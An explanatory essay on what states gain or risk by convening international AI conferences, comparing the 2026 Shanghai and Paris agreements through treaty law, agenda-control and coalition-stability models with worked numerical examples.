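# International AI conferences: do they strengthen or isolate the states that call them?

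## What a state does when it calls an AI conference

An international AI conference is a meeting that one state, or a small group of states, calls so that governments can discuss artificial intelligence and, usually, endorse a common text. Many of the conferences since 2023 have dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and governments have since met to discuss military uses of AI, the supply of chips, and poorer countries' access to AI. The convener is the state, or group of states, that proposes and calls the conference, whether or not it also hosts it. Conveners spend money and use up diplomatic goodwill on these events, and it is not obvious what they gain in return.

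Two conferences in 2026 show the difficulty. On 16 July, in Shanghai, 29 states signed an agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). On 9 November, six states signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration from a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists them as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.

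The number of signatories is a poor measure of whether China did better than France. The 29 states that signed in Shanghai were founding an organisation with a headquarters, while the six that signed in Paris were endorsing promises about frontier models, alongside ten companies that included OpenAI and Anthropic. A signature also doesn't show which side a state has taken. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan signed in Shanghai three weeks after joining Pax Silica, a US-led group that works on supply chains for chips and minerals. Neither count shows whether the convener gained influence.

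### From proposal to follow-up

A conference begins with a proposal, often long before anyone meets. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), China made its proposal on 26 July 2025, almost a year before the signing. President Xi Jinping then promoted the idea at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' portion.

The convener then decides whom to invite, and the choices vary widely. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts attendance at 100 people at Bletchley, over 1,000 in Paris in 2025 and a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi in 2026, the first of these summits that was not invitation-only. The choice of dates can also exclude people. The New Delhi summit fell on the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away, as the former White House science official Alondra Nelson pointed out. Conveners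 may also invite companies. In June 2026, France brought executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies.

The convener usually writes the draft, so other governments propose changes to a document whose subject and order the convener chose. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) observed that the host has a large say over the agenda in the AI summit series that began at Bletchley. The host can also change the title. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that France replaced "safety" with "action" in 2025, and that "action" largely meant adoption of AI.

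A conference's decision rule determines whether one state can block a text. Under a consensus rule, any participant can block a decision by objecting. At treaty conferences, the default comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main body of rules on how states make treaties. It allows two thirds of the states present and voting to adopt a text, unless the same majority chooses another rule. At summits, the convener often publishes a declaration and each government decides whether to add its name. A government that refuses is left off the list but cannot stop the text.

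A state that convenes an AI conference under a consensus rule may have to weaken the text until the most reluctant participant accepts it, and it risks ending with no text at all. If the text is instead open for signature, the convener can keep the wording it wants but may get fewer signatories. A short list of signatories may therefore reflect a demanding text, an unpopular convener or a rule that made refusing easy, and readers cannot tell which from the list alone.

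People often confuse endorsement with signature. An endorsement is a state's public support for a text that creates no legal duty. Governments do "sign" declarations in the everyday sense, but unlike signing a treaty, this doesn't start a legal procedure.

The last step is follow-up, if there is any. The AI summit series has hosts named through 2028 but still runs on an ad hoc secretariat, which Velasco and colleagues think limits its long-term effect on policy. The United Nations held a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, as participants pointed out in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues. The dialogue also shows why it helps to distinguish the convener from other roles. The General Assembly created it, it met in Switzerland, and the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it.

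### Declarations, treaties and organisations

A declaration is a joint statement of views or aims. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) explains that drafters often choose the word to show that they do not intend a legal obligation, but that parts of international law have grown out of declarations. Its example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, whose provisions have since become binding as customary law. A declaration can also be a treaty, because the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its name.

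A political commitment goes further than a statement of views because a government promises to do something specific. International law does not oblige the government to keep that promise, and the penalty for breaking it is embarrassment or the loss of whatever the other side promised in return. One document can contain both statements and commitments. The Paris Call, for example, has general language about shared responsibility and a promise by developers to build in ways of shutting their models down. The boundary between political commitments and law is unsettled enough that the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, is drafting conclusions on "non-legally binding international agreements". Fife (2026) presented five of them in June on behalf of the commission's drafting committee. The commission's special rapporteur, Mathias Forteau, has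 warned that such agreements may still have some legal effect (quoted by ICLRC).

A treaty can create a binding commitment, which is a duty under international law. A state takes on that duty by consenting to the treaty, usually by ratifying it.

1. Negotiators adopt the text, by a vote, by initialling it or by signing it.
2. Governments sign. Where the signature is subject to ratification, it does not yet establish the state's consent, according to the United Nations glossary that a Canadian library federation reproduces in FOPL's *Useful to know in the context of TPP and copyright treaties*. A signatory does have to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.
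3. States ratify, typically after a vote in parliament. A state that never signed may be able to join later by accession, which has the same legal effect, as the IAEA's *Glossary of select depositary terms* sets out.
4. The treaty reaches entry into force, the moment it starts to bind its parties, usually after a set number of ratifications. The UN protocol on abolishing the death penalty needed ten, and took effect three months after the tenth, according to the World Coalition Against the Death Penalty's *Glossary of the Second Optional Protocol*.

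A treaty normally creates a permanent organisation, which has a headquarters, staff and a budget that can continue after the ministers have gone home. Early membership is a poor guide to how large an organisation will become. Fifty states signed the convention that created the World Intellectual Property Organization in July 1967. It entered into force in April 1970 and had 194 parties by 2025. China's organisation is still at an early stage. By early November 2026, 38 founding members had signed its agreement, and China had become the first of them to approve it, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reported. Approval is the step that usually expresses a state's consent to be bound.

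A treaty also has a depositary, a custodian who keeps the authentic text and records who has joined. Declarations often lack one, and as a result the published versions of the Paris Call differ. The Canadian list has six states. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, has nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits one of the ten companies, Sakana AI. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on the French presidency's site, includes "verification" among the urgent priorities, and the Canadian version does not. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements and updates are under way, so the figure of six states is correct for the day itself but not for much longer.

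The main forums have produced results of all these kinds.

| Forum | Convener | Year | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | 2023 | Declaration |
| Responsible AI in the Military Domain, The Hague | Netherlands, with South Korea | 2023 | Non-binding call to action |
| AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and United Kingdom | 2024 | Declaration and company commitments |
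| Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe | 2024 | Treaty |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | France, with India | 2025 | Declaration |
| Pax Silica | United States | 2025 | Non-binding declaration, then a standing group |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India | 2026 | Declaration |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva | UN General Assembly | 2026 | Recurring discussion |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai | China | 2026 | Treaty founding an organisation |
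| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | France | 2026 | Declaration by states and companies |

### Why frontier AI is an unusual subject

Most governments that negotiate over frontier AI have no comparable systems of their own, whereas many that negotiate over landmines or warships own some. The United States accounts for roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for about 15 per cent, leaving about a tenth for all other countries, according to a United Nations scientific panel whose report Tanner and colleagues summarise. Within the two leading countries, a few companies build the top models.

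A government without a frontier developer gives up very little when it endorses limits on frontier models. Its endorsement may be sincere, but it does not change what anybody trains. Such governments tend to want access. Countries that cannot build leading models or obtain the hardware must choose between "dependence and weakness", in the words of a paper announced in the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most states therefore want the training and computing power a convener can offer more than they want limits on frontier models. This alone could explain some of the gap between Shanghai and Paris.

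The other complication is that the conduct in question is that of companies, which cannot ratify a treaty. They can sign declarations, as ten did in Paris, but only a government with authority over a developer can turn its promise into law. The United States, which has the most developers, has chosen a lighter approach. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

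The other states still have leverage, but it is indirect. Some make equipment or parts that chip production depends on, and others have large markets or cheap power for data centres. A conference text that never mentions chips or markets makes no use of that leverage.

### Five measures of what the convener gained

A count of signatories is the easiest evidence to find and probably the least informative. Five measures together do better.

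1. **Who endorsed, as a share of who came.** The denominator is often bad. The Shanghai conference that followed the signing drew representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Twenty-nine signatories would be 28 per cent of that, but the 102 includes organisations, so the share of states was higher. More states signed later: Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam doing so on 31 July. For Paris no share is possible from the published figure, because the "around 50" participants whom Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported were individuals, company heads among them.

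2. **Whether the pivotal states endorsed.** A pivotal state is one without whose consent the agreement cannot achieve its purpose, so the answer depends on the purpose. An organisation that trains officials can work without the United States. A limit on frontier models cannot, and it would be weak without China. Neither signed the Paris Call.

3. **How binding the text is.** Legal form and content need separate attention, since a treaty may ask almost nothing of its parties and a declaration may be quite exact. China's foreign ministry describes the Shanghai agreement as a basis for cooperation and governance, and its summary mentions no limit on what members may build. Ratification would bind a state to membership, which is a real duty, but a different one from restraint.

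4. **What outlived the meeting.** A secretariat, a budget, a date for the next session or a reporting duty would all count. A closing photograph would not.

5. **What happened to the convener's influence elsewhere.** This is closest to the real question and the hardest to observe. Useful signs include whether other states back the convener's candidates and proposals in other bodies, and whether they return when it calls again.

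The fifth measure would show isolation, which means that the convener ends with fewer partners or less influence than if it had not called the conference. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the conference, so a list of participants cannot establish isolation. The closest substitutes are comparing the convener's position before and after, and comparing its results with those of similar states that called no conference. A small turnout does not by itself mean isolation. A state that finds only five partners for a declaration may have lost nothing by asking, unless the attempt drove another state into a rival forum or revealed a weakness that others had not noticed.

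An isolated convener is also easily confused with an isolated refuser, a state that stays out while most others sign. At the Paris summit of February 2025, 58 countries signed the declaration, including China and India, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and the United Kingdom did not. The two refusers were isolated by headcount, but the United States had most of the world's frontier developers. Its vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. France, the host, had gathered many signatures but lacked the American one, which a limit on frontier models would have needed most.

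A state's refusal to sign need not be permanent, either. The United Kingdom convened the Bletchley summit, declined to sign in Paris fifteen months later, and by November 2026 was on the Dutch list of states behind Macron's new declaration. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in that November meeting, though the United States again did not sign.

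## What control over the agenda and the chair gives the convener

A convener usually controls the chair as well as the first draft, because it either runs the meeting itself or chooses who does. Political scientists have studied both powers for decades, but in other settings, looking at the chair in the European Union, the United Nations and trade talks, and at control of the agenda in American local referendums. Their theories can explain how and under what conditions a convener might gain influence, but not how often this happens.

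### Why governments accept a chair

Governments guard their right to decide, yet they routinely let one state or official run their meetings. *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (Tallberg, 2006) attributes this to the ways talks among many states fail when nobody is in charge.

A chair who sets the order of votes can sometimes decide which text wins. Suppose three governments are choosing between a text on model testing, one on access to chips and one on training for officials. The first government ranks them in that order. The second prefers chips, then training, then testing, and the third prefers training, then testing, then chips. Two of the three prefer testing to chips, two prefer chips to training, and two prefer training to testing, so each text would lose a vote against one of the others. If each government votes for the text it prefers at each step, a chair who wants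 testing can put chips against training first. Chips will win that vote and then lose to testing.

Talks also fail because governments hide what they would accept. If a government admits that it could accept strict limits, others will demand them, so it has reason to claim otherwise. When every government does this, they can miss a deal that all of them prefer to no deal. A chair can meet each delegation in private, learn its real limits and write a single draft that falls within them. The chair also speaks for the group to outsiders, such as states that want to join later.

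These tasks give the chair advantages that it can use for its own benefit. It knows better than anyone else what each participant would accept, and it often has a secretariat with experts on the subject and on procedure. It also decides when sessions take place, whether the whole group or a few delegations negotiate, who speaks, and how the summary of the meeting reads. Tallberg expects chairs to exploit these advantages. Usually several agreements would leave every participant better off than no agreement, and the chair can steer the talks towards the one it likes best. The others have reason to accept this because they still gain.

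How much a chair can influence the outcome depends largely on the rules. Under a consensus rule, few agreements are possible, so the chair has little to choose from. Under majority voting, the chair doesn't need the votes of the states that make the most extreme demands. The chair's influence also depends on how the chair is chosen. Where states take turns, each tolerates some self-interest from the current chair because its own turn will come. Where states elect a chair, they can pick one with moderate or weak preferences and monitor it. A chair who is an official of an international organisation will mostly promote that organisation's goals.

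The convener of an AI summit does not fit neatly into any of these arrangements. Hosts of the series that began at Bletchley have taken turns, but most invited governments will never host and so have no future turn to protect. A self-appointed convener also lacks the consent that Tallberg's argument depends on, and governments that never asked for a broker have less reason to confide in one. Such a convener probably learns less in private than Tallberg's chairs do, although it has, if anything, more control over the draft and the timetable.

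Tallberg also sets out a rival account, drawn from sociology, in which chairs persuade others because they hold a respected office and seem fair. On that account, a chair that visibly pursues its own interests loses the trust that made it influential. The two accounts therefore have opposite implications for how hard a convener should press its own interests.

Case studies suggest that chairs have influence under certain conditions. Tallberg found support for the theory in negotiations chaired by Germany and France during their EU presidencies. Clingendael's *The Chair in the UN Context* (2005) concluded from three cases that a chair can matter a great deal, provided the balance of power among states favours the chair's aims. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, who examined four UN cases, add the chair's mandate and resources to the conditions. But the Clingendael researchers picked cases in which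 the chair had been particularly influential, so their findings don't show how common such influence is, which has to be measured statistically.

### What a middle power can supply

*Political leadership and regime formation* (Young, 1991) distinguishes three forms of leadership in the bargaining that creates international institutions. Structural leaders turn material resources into leverage, for example by offering access to their market or threatening to withdraw it. Entrepreneurial leaders use negotiating skill to frame the issues and put deals together. Intellectual leaders supply ideas that change how the participants understand the problem. Young thinks much of the work of creating institutions happens through the interaction of these forms of leadership, which suggests that a state with only one form needs partners.

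A middle power is a state with diplomatic weight but without a great power's resources. It can supply entrepreneurial leadership with little more than good diplomats, time and a reputation for fairness. It can also supply intellectual leadership, for instance by commissioning research or proposing a definition that others adopt. It mostly can't supply structural leadership over frontier AI, because the United States and China have most of the computing power.

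One partial exception is the Netherlands, home to ASML, the dominant maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. But to use that leverage at a conference, the Dutch government would have to threaten export restrictions, which would hurt a Dutch company and annoy the states it had invited. In practice, a middle power that wants limits on frontier models relies on persuasion, and what it can achieve depends heavily on what the pivotal state will accept.

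### A worked example

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analyzed what a proposer gains when others can only accept or refuse. In their model, an official who wants the largest possible budget, such as a school superintendent, proposes a spending figure in a local referendum. If the voters reject it, a fallback budget applies, which the law has usually fixed in advance. Voters can't hold out for the figure they like best, because nobody will offer it. The official therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority likes at least as well as the fallback.

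The same reasoning works for a conference with one convener and one pivotal state. On a scale from 0 to 10 for the strictness of limits on frontier models, the status quo is 0 because there are no agreed limits yet. The pivotal state wants 3 and the convener wants 8. The example assumes that the pivotal state dislikes a text that is too strict as much as one that is too lax by the same amount. If it refuses the convener's text, the limits stay at 0, which is 3 points from what it wants. A text at 6 is also 3 points away, so the pivotal state accepts anything up to 6. The convener therefore proposes 6, and the pivotal state accepts it.

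More generally, if the pivotal state wants *p* and a refusal leaves it at a lower level *s*, it accepts anything up to 2*p* − *s*. The convener gets that level or the one it prefers, whichever is lower. If the pivotal state had written the text in the example, the result would have been 3, so control of the draft moves the result 3 points in the convener's favour.

| Situation | What the pivotal state accepts | Result |
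|---|---|---|
| It wants 3, and refusal leaves it at 0 | 0 to 6 | 6 |
| It wants 5, and refusal leaves it at 0 | 0 to 10 | 8, the convener's favourite |
| It wants 3, and weak rules at 2 already exist | 2 to 4 | 4 |
| It wants 3, and a rival forum offers 4 | 2 to 4 | 4 |
| It wants 0 | Only 0 | An empty text, or a strict one without the pivotal state |

Romer and Rosenthal's main result is that the proposer gets more when the fallback is worse. When the fallback is no rules, the pivotal state accepts a text at 6, but when modest rules already exist, it accepts only 4. If a serious accident made the lack of rules more alarming, the pivotal state would accept something above 6. This suggests that a convener does best to call a conference when doing nothing looks bad, though it has little control over when that happens.

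A rival forum changes the pivotal state's outside option, which is what that state gets if it refuses the convener's draft. A rival text at 4 is only 1 point from what the pivotal state wants, so that state will no longer accept anything stricter than 4. A rival text at 2 would have the same effect. Either way, the value of writing the draft falls from 3 points to 1.

If the pivotal state wants no limits, clever drafting won't get it to accept any. The convener can publish an empty text that everyone signs. If the decision rule allows, it can instead publish a strict text, at 8, that the pivotal state refuses, which leaves the most important developers free to carry on as before. The strict text may still be useful if the convener expects the pivotal state to change its mind, or wants a standard to criticise it by.

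Under a consensus rule, a single government that accepts nothing above 2 would lower the text from 6 to 2, even if the agreement could work well without that government.

Romer and Rosenthal also assume that there is only one vote and that the proposer knows exactly what voters will accept. AI conferences recur, and their conveners have to guess. Suppose the convener knows only that the pivotal state's ceiling is either 4 or 6, with equal probability. A text at 6 succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the outcome at 0, for an average of 3. A text at 4 always succeeds, so it is the better choice. If the convener could learn the true ceiling beforehand, it would get 6 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 5. The private knowledge that Tallberg describes therefore raises the convener's average by 1 point in this example. The pivotal state has a good reason to pretend that its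 ceiling is 4.

The effect of repeated proposals is less clear. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, showed that a proposer who can make one proposal after another, fitting each to what has already passed, gets its favourite outcome if the policy has enough dimensions. Using a different model, Diermeier and Fong (2008), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, found that the power to propose is worth less when the proposer can reopen what has passed, because members without that power protect one another's benefits. Both models concern legislatures, where a majority can impose a decision on the rest. A summit cannot impose anything on a pivotal state, so the first result gives a convener of AI talks little reason to expect the same success.

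### Rival forums

Forum shopping means choosing the venue whose rules or membership suit one's own side. *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy* (Davis, 2009) argues that governments on both sides of a trade negotiation do this. *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* (Busch, 2007) adds that a government with a trade complaint considers whom a ruling would affect, because it may want a precedent that covers all its trading partners, only a few of them, or no precedent at all. A government might likewise prefer to discuss limits on AI models in a small group and access to computing power at the United Nations, where poorer countries are in the majority.

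A dissatisfied group can go further and use one institution to challenge another. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane 2014) names this practice and describes two forms of it. In regime shifting, the group moves its business to an existing body with friendlier rules. In competitive regime creation, it sets up a new one. Either way, the group needs an outside option that serves its interests. Morse and Keohane normally expect the established body to adapt when it faces a real threat of this kind. A split becomes likely when that body does not believe the threat or when someone with a veto blocks the change.

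Their intellectual property example is the closest real case to the take-it-or-leave-it offer in the model. In the 1980s American companies wanted stronger patent protection abroad, but developing countries resisted in the World Intellectual Property Organization, where each country had one vote. Rich countries moved the subject into the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization. The 1994 agreement was almost identical to a draft the trade secretariat had prepared. A developing country that refused it would have lost the benefits of the tariff cuts in the wider deal, so the rich countries had in effect made the fallback bad enough that the others would accept nearly anything. No convener of an AI conference has had comparable leverage over the United States or China.

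Germany's example is easier for a middle power to copy. The German government thought the International Energy Agency, which dates from the oil shock of the 1970s, paid too little attention to renewable energy. With support from Denmark and Spain, it led the creation of the International Renewable Energy Agency, despite strong resistance from the older agency's secretariat and the United States. Seventy-five states signed at the founding conference in Bonn in January 2009. Four years later the new agency had well over 100 signatories, including the United States, and the older agency seemed to have become more supportive of renewables.

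Germany set up its agency without the United States, which was reluctant to join, and did not end up isolated. But the agency could be useful without the United States, and Washington gave up far less by joining later than it would by accepting limits on frontier models. The agency is therefore a better precedent for an organisation for training and access, such as China's, than for the Paris Call.

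Creating a new forum may also be a bargaining move. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that rival institutions reduce the gains from cooperation in the short run, and that this loss convinces others that the challengers are serious. The two institutions may then reach an accommodation.

Great powers have another kind of outside option, which is that they can sometimes act alone. In *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, Voeten (2001) used a game-theoretic model to show that this ability helps a superpower win agreements that other states would otherwise veto, though usually not on the terms it likes best. A middle power that calls a conference on frontier AI cannot credibly threaten to act alone, because it cannot limit the leading models by itself.

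### What convening can cost

The most visible risk is that a pivotal state publicly refuses to sign. Outsiders could only guess at its position before the conference, and once it refuses, governments that were wavering may conclude that the project is hopeless. The state may also find it harder to change course after defending its refusal in public. France took this risk with its 2025 summit, where the United States declined to sign the declaration. A convener can sound governments out in private first, but they still have the same reasons to mislead it.

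The convener may weaken the text so that other states will accept it. Even the United States has had to do this. In 2003 it launched the Proliferation Security Initiative with ten partners to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, and it may have hoped that the UN Security Council would give the initiative a clearer legal basis. According to Morse and Keohane, the resolution the Council adopted in 2004, after months of contentious talks, does not mention the initiative, and China insisted on removing every reference to "interdictions". The resolution still called on states to cooperate against trafficking in such weapons, which brought the law somewhat closer to what the United States wanted.

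A weak text can also make the next one weaker. In the worked example, a first conference that produced a text at 1 would raise the fallback from 0 to 1, and the pivotal state would then accept nothing above 5 at the next conference. This happens only if governments follow the weak text, because otherwise the fallback stays at 0.

Invitations can also cause offence. A small meeting is easier to steer, but the states left out have a reason to join or build a rival. Governments that are invited may resent having little influence. *Power politics in the WTO* (2003), by the campaign group Focus on the Global South, quotes a delegate who said that 20 developing countries sent a letter asking for changes to the draft declaration before the World Trade Organization's 2001 meeting in Doha, and that the chair refused. The delegate complained that these countries had taken part and had "simply been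 ignored". This is one side's version.

### Whether hosting buys only prestige

A sceptic could accept most of this and still say that hosting brings only prestige, because if a text succeeds only when the great powers want it, the convener has contributed little more than the venue. Clingendael's finding that chairs need a favourable balance of power fits this view, as does the worked example when the pivotal state wants 0.

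The usual reply is that invitation lists and first drafts have effects that outlast the publicity. *New Multilateralism* (2021) traces the G7 to a 1975 summit of Western market democracies at Rambouillet, France. Half a century later, France could still use the group to seat AI executives beside heads of government. Drafts can have equally lasting effects, as the 1994 agreement on intellectual property shows.

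The intellectual property draft is weaker evidence than it looks. The largest trading powers wanted roughly what was in it, and their support may explain its survival better than the advantage of writing first does. Few scholars write about drafts that disappeared at the first session, so the ones people remember are also a biased sample. Rambouillet is better evidence that a guest list can last, but the guests were leading market economies that might have formed a club anyway, and France would have belonged to it whoever sent the invitations. A convener that would otherwise have had no seat should gain more, provided the group keeps meeting after that state's turn as host.

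## When other states join: models of coalitions

The take-it-or-leave-it model of agenda control has only one pivotal state. Limits on frontier AI would need at least two, the United States and China, and most conveners want many more signatories. When several states have to act, one of them may like the agreement but still prefer to stay out, because it would benefit from the others' restraint without giving anything up. Economists call this free-riding and have studied it mainly in environmental treaties, where the cleaner air also reaches countries that never signed. Their models can show which coalitions would last given certain costs and benefits, but not what a particular government would give up by limiting AI, which most governments probably don't know either.

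### Agreements that enforce themselves

No outside authority can make a sovereign state keep a treaty. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore looked for agreements that each state would keep out of self-interest. In this literature, a coalition is stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes the usual game, which has two stages. First, some states form a coalition while the rest stay out. Then the members act as a single player, and each outsider does what is best for itself.

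Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, also require a coalition to be profitable, meaning that its members do better than they would with no agreement. They find that such coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries.

In a simple example, ten equal states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers. A state that does so loses 10 units of benefit, but the reduced risk is worth 3 units to every state, including itself. A state acting alone would lose 10 to gain 3, so it does nothing. In a coalition of *k* members, each member's net gain is 3*k* − 10, while each outsider gains the full 3*k*.

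| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0, because the others stop | The coalition never starts |
| 4 | 2 | 0, because the others stop | Stable |
| 5 | 5 | 12, because the other four continue | A member leaves |
| 10 | 20 | 27, because the other nine continue | A member leaves |

Members first gain from the coalition when there are four of them, and a coalition of that size is stable. If one of the four left, the other three would lose 1 each and would stop cooperating, so the leaver would lose its gain of 2. No outsider would become the fifth member, because it gets 12 by staying out and would get 5 by joining. All ten states would be much better off if they all joined, with 20 each, but any one of them could then get 27 by leaving.

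At four members, each outsider gets six times as much as a member. Every state would therefore prefer the coalition to form without it, and has a reason to wait and see who else joins. This is awkward for a convener, because calling the conference shows the others that it is keen, and they may conclude that it will restrain its developers anyway. The convener is still better off with the coalition, getting 2 instead of 0, but it does worse than the states that stay out.

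The number four comes from the costs and benefits in the example, but richer models also tend to produce small coalitions. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) let countries choose how much to cut their emissions, not just whether to. With identical countries, the only stable coalitions had two or three members, however many countries there were. Ten countries would split into five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level. Nordhaus calls this the "small coalition paradox". *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a study for the UN's food agency (FAO), similarly concludes that a few countries can gain a lot by cooperating, as the four parties to the North Pacific fur seal treaty did, but that a great many can sustain cooperation only when it gains them little.

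Some demanding treaties do have nearly universal membership. Osmani and Tol point out that the basic model cannot explain one of them, the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But the protocol restricts trade in those chemicals with non-members, a penalty the basic model leaves out. Nordhaus reports Barrett's finding that very few treaties get countries to do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway, and that the ones that succeed include penalties from outside the problem.

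### Benefits that only members get

Suppose each member of the ten-state coalition also gets something that outsiders don't, such as access to advanced chips. A state that left would still save 10 in costs and lose the 3 it gained from its own restraint, so it would come out 7 ahead before counting the loss of the members-only benefit. If that benefit is worth more than 7, no state leaves.

Nordhaus tested this idea on climate policy with a model of 15 regions. Members of a climate club agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. He ran 44 versions, combining four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent. With no tariff, no region joined. In one example, all the rich countries except the United States have joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton. The United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if the club had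 no tariff, but would gain $44.1 billion if the tariff were 4 per cent.

The more a club's members have to give up, the larger the penalty on outsiders has to be. In Nordhaus's model of a climate club, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains at a carbon price of $25 a ton, but at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and he proposes changing trade law to forbid it. An AI club that tried to penalise the United States or China could not count on them not retaliating.

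Another difficulty is that a club's benefit often depends on its size. A tariff wall around two small economies hardly hurts anyone. Suppose that in the ten-state example, each member gains 1 from the club for every other member. In a full coalition this benefit is 9, which is enough to hold the coalition together. But a coalition of three is also stable. Each member's total payoff is 1, and a fourth state would get 5 by joining and 9 by staying out. A state gains by joining only once eight others are in, so a convener with a good idea for a club could easily get stuck at three.

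In proposals for AI, the benefit is usually access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions for frontier AI, including a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In all four, access to advanced chips is a key incentive to take part.

Access to models could serve the same purpose, and the United States has shown that it can withhold that access. In June 2026, according to Brookings, an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Nordhaus's tariffs work partly because they bring a small gain to the countries that levy them. Cutting off customers costs the seller money,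 so a threat to do so for the sake of a treaty is less believable. A convener that has neither chips nor leading models cannot make the threat unless a state that has them joins first.

### When two states matter most

The example's least realistic assumption is that the ten states are equal. Suppose instead that restraint by each of two leaders is worth 12 to every state, and restraint by each of the other eight is worth 0.75. Full participation still gives every state 30 for a cost of 10. But if the eight form a coalition without the leaders, each gets 6 for a cost of 10, so they would be better off doing nothing. A benefit reserved for members could persuade them to join anyway. The agreement would then include eight of the ten states but achieve only a fifth of the possible reduction in risk.

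With these numbers, each leader would restrain itself even alone, because it would gain 12 and lose 10. The United States and China haven't done so, which suggests that they would lose more than that or that they see less benefit in restraint. If each leader would lose 20 by restraining itself, neither would act alone, but if both did, each would come out 4 ahead. Their coalition is stable because each would abandon restraint if the other did. If the loss is 30, each would end up 6 behind even if both took part.

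The other eight states would each gain 24 from a deal between the leaders, so they have good reason to pay for one. If each contributed 2, in money or market access, each leader would receive 8 and gain 2 overall. Carraro and Siniscalco found that such payments can enlarge a coalition if countries commit themselves in some way. Without commitment, states can free-ride on the payments too. In the example, the deal would survive if one of the eight kept its 2, so each has an incentive not to contribute.

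Nordhaus is more sceptical about payments. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the division, two of them can agree on 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then make one of them a better offer, so no division is stable. He therefore leaves payments between countries out of his club.

Unlike the ten states in the example, many governments at AI conferences have no frontier developer to restrain, so they give up nothing by signing. Fifty of them could sign without any reduction in risk, while a signature from a state that leads in AI would be informative even if nobody else signed.

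### Waiting until enough states have joined

A state that restrains itself before its rivals do may fall behind. Treaties can avoid this with a minimum-participation clause, under which they bind no state until a set number have ratified them. Almost all international environmental treaties have one, according to McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2015).

Suppose the treaty in the equal-states example takes effect only if all ten states join. A state that refuses now gets 0 instead of 27, because its refusal blocks the treaty, while a state that joins gets 20. Joining early is also safe, because no state is bound until all ten have joined. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes such rules as a response to uncertainty about whether others are willing to cooperate.

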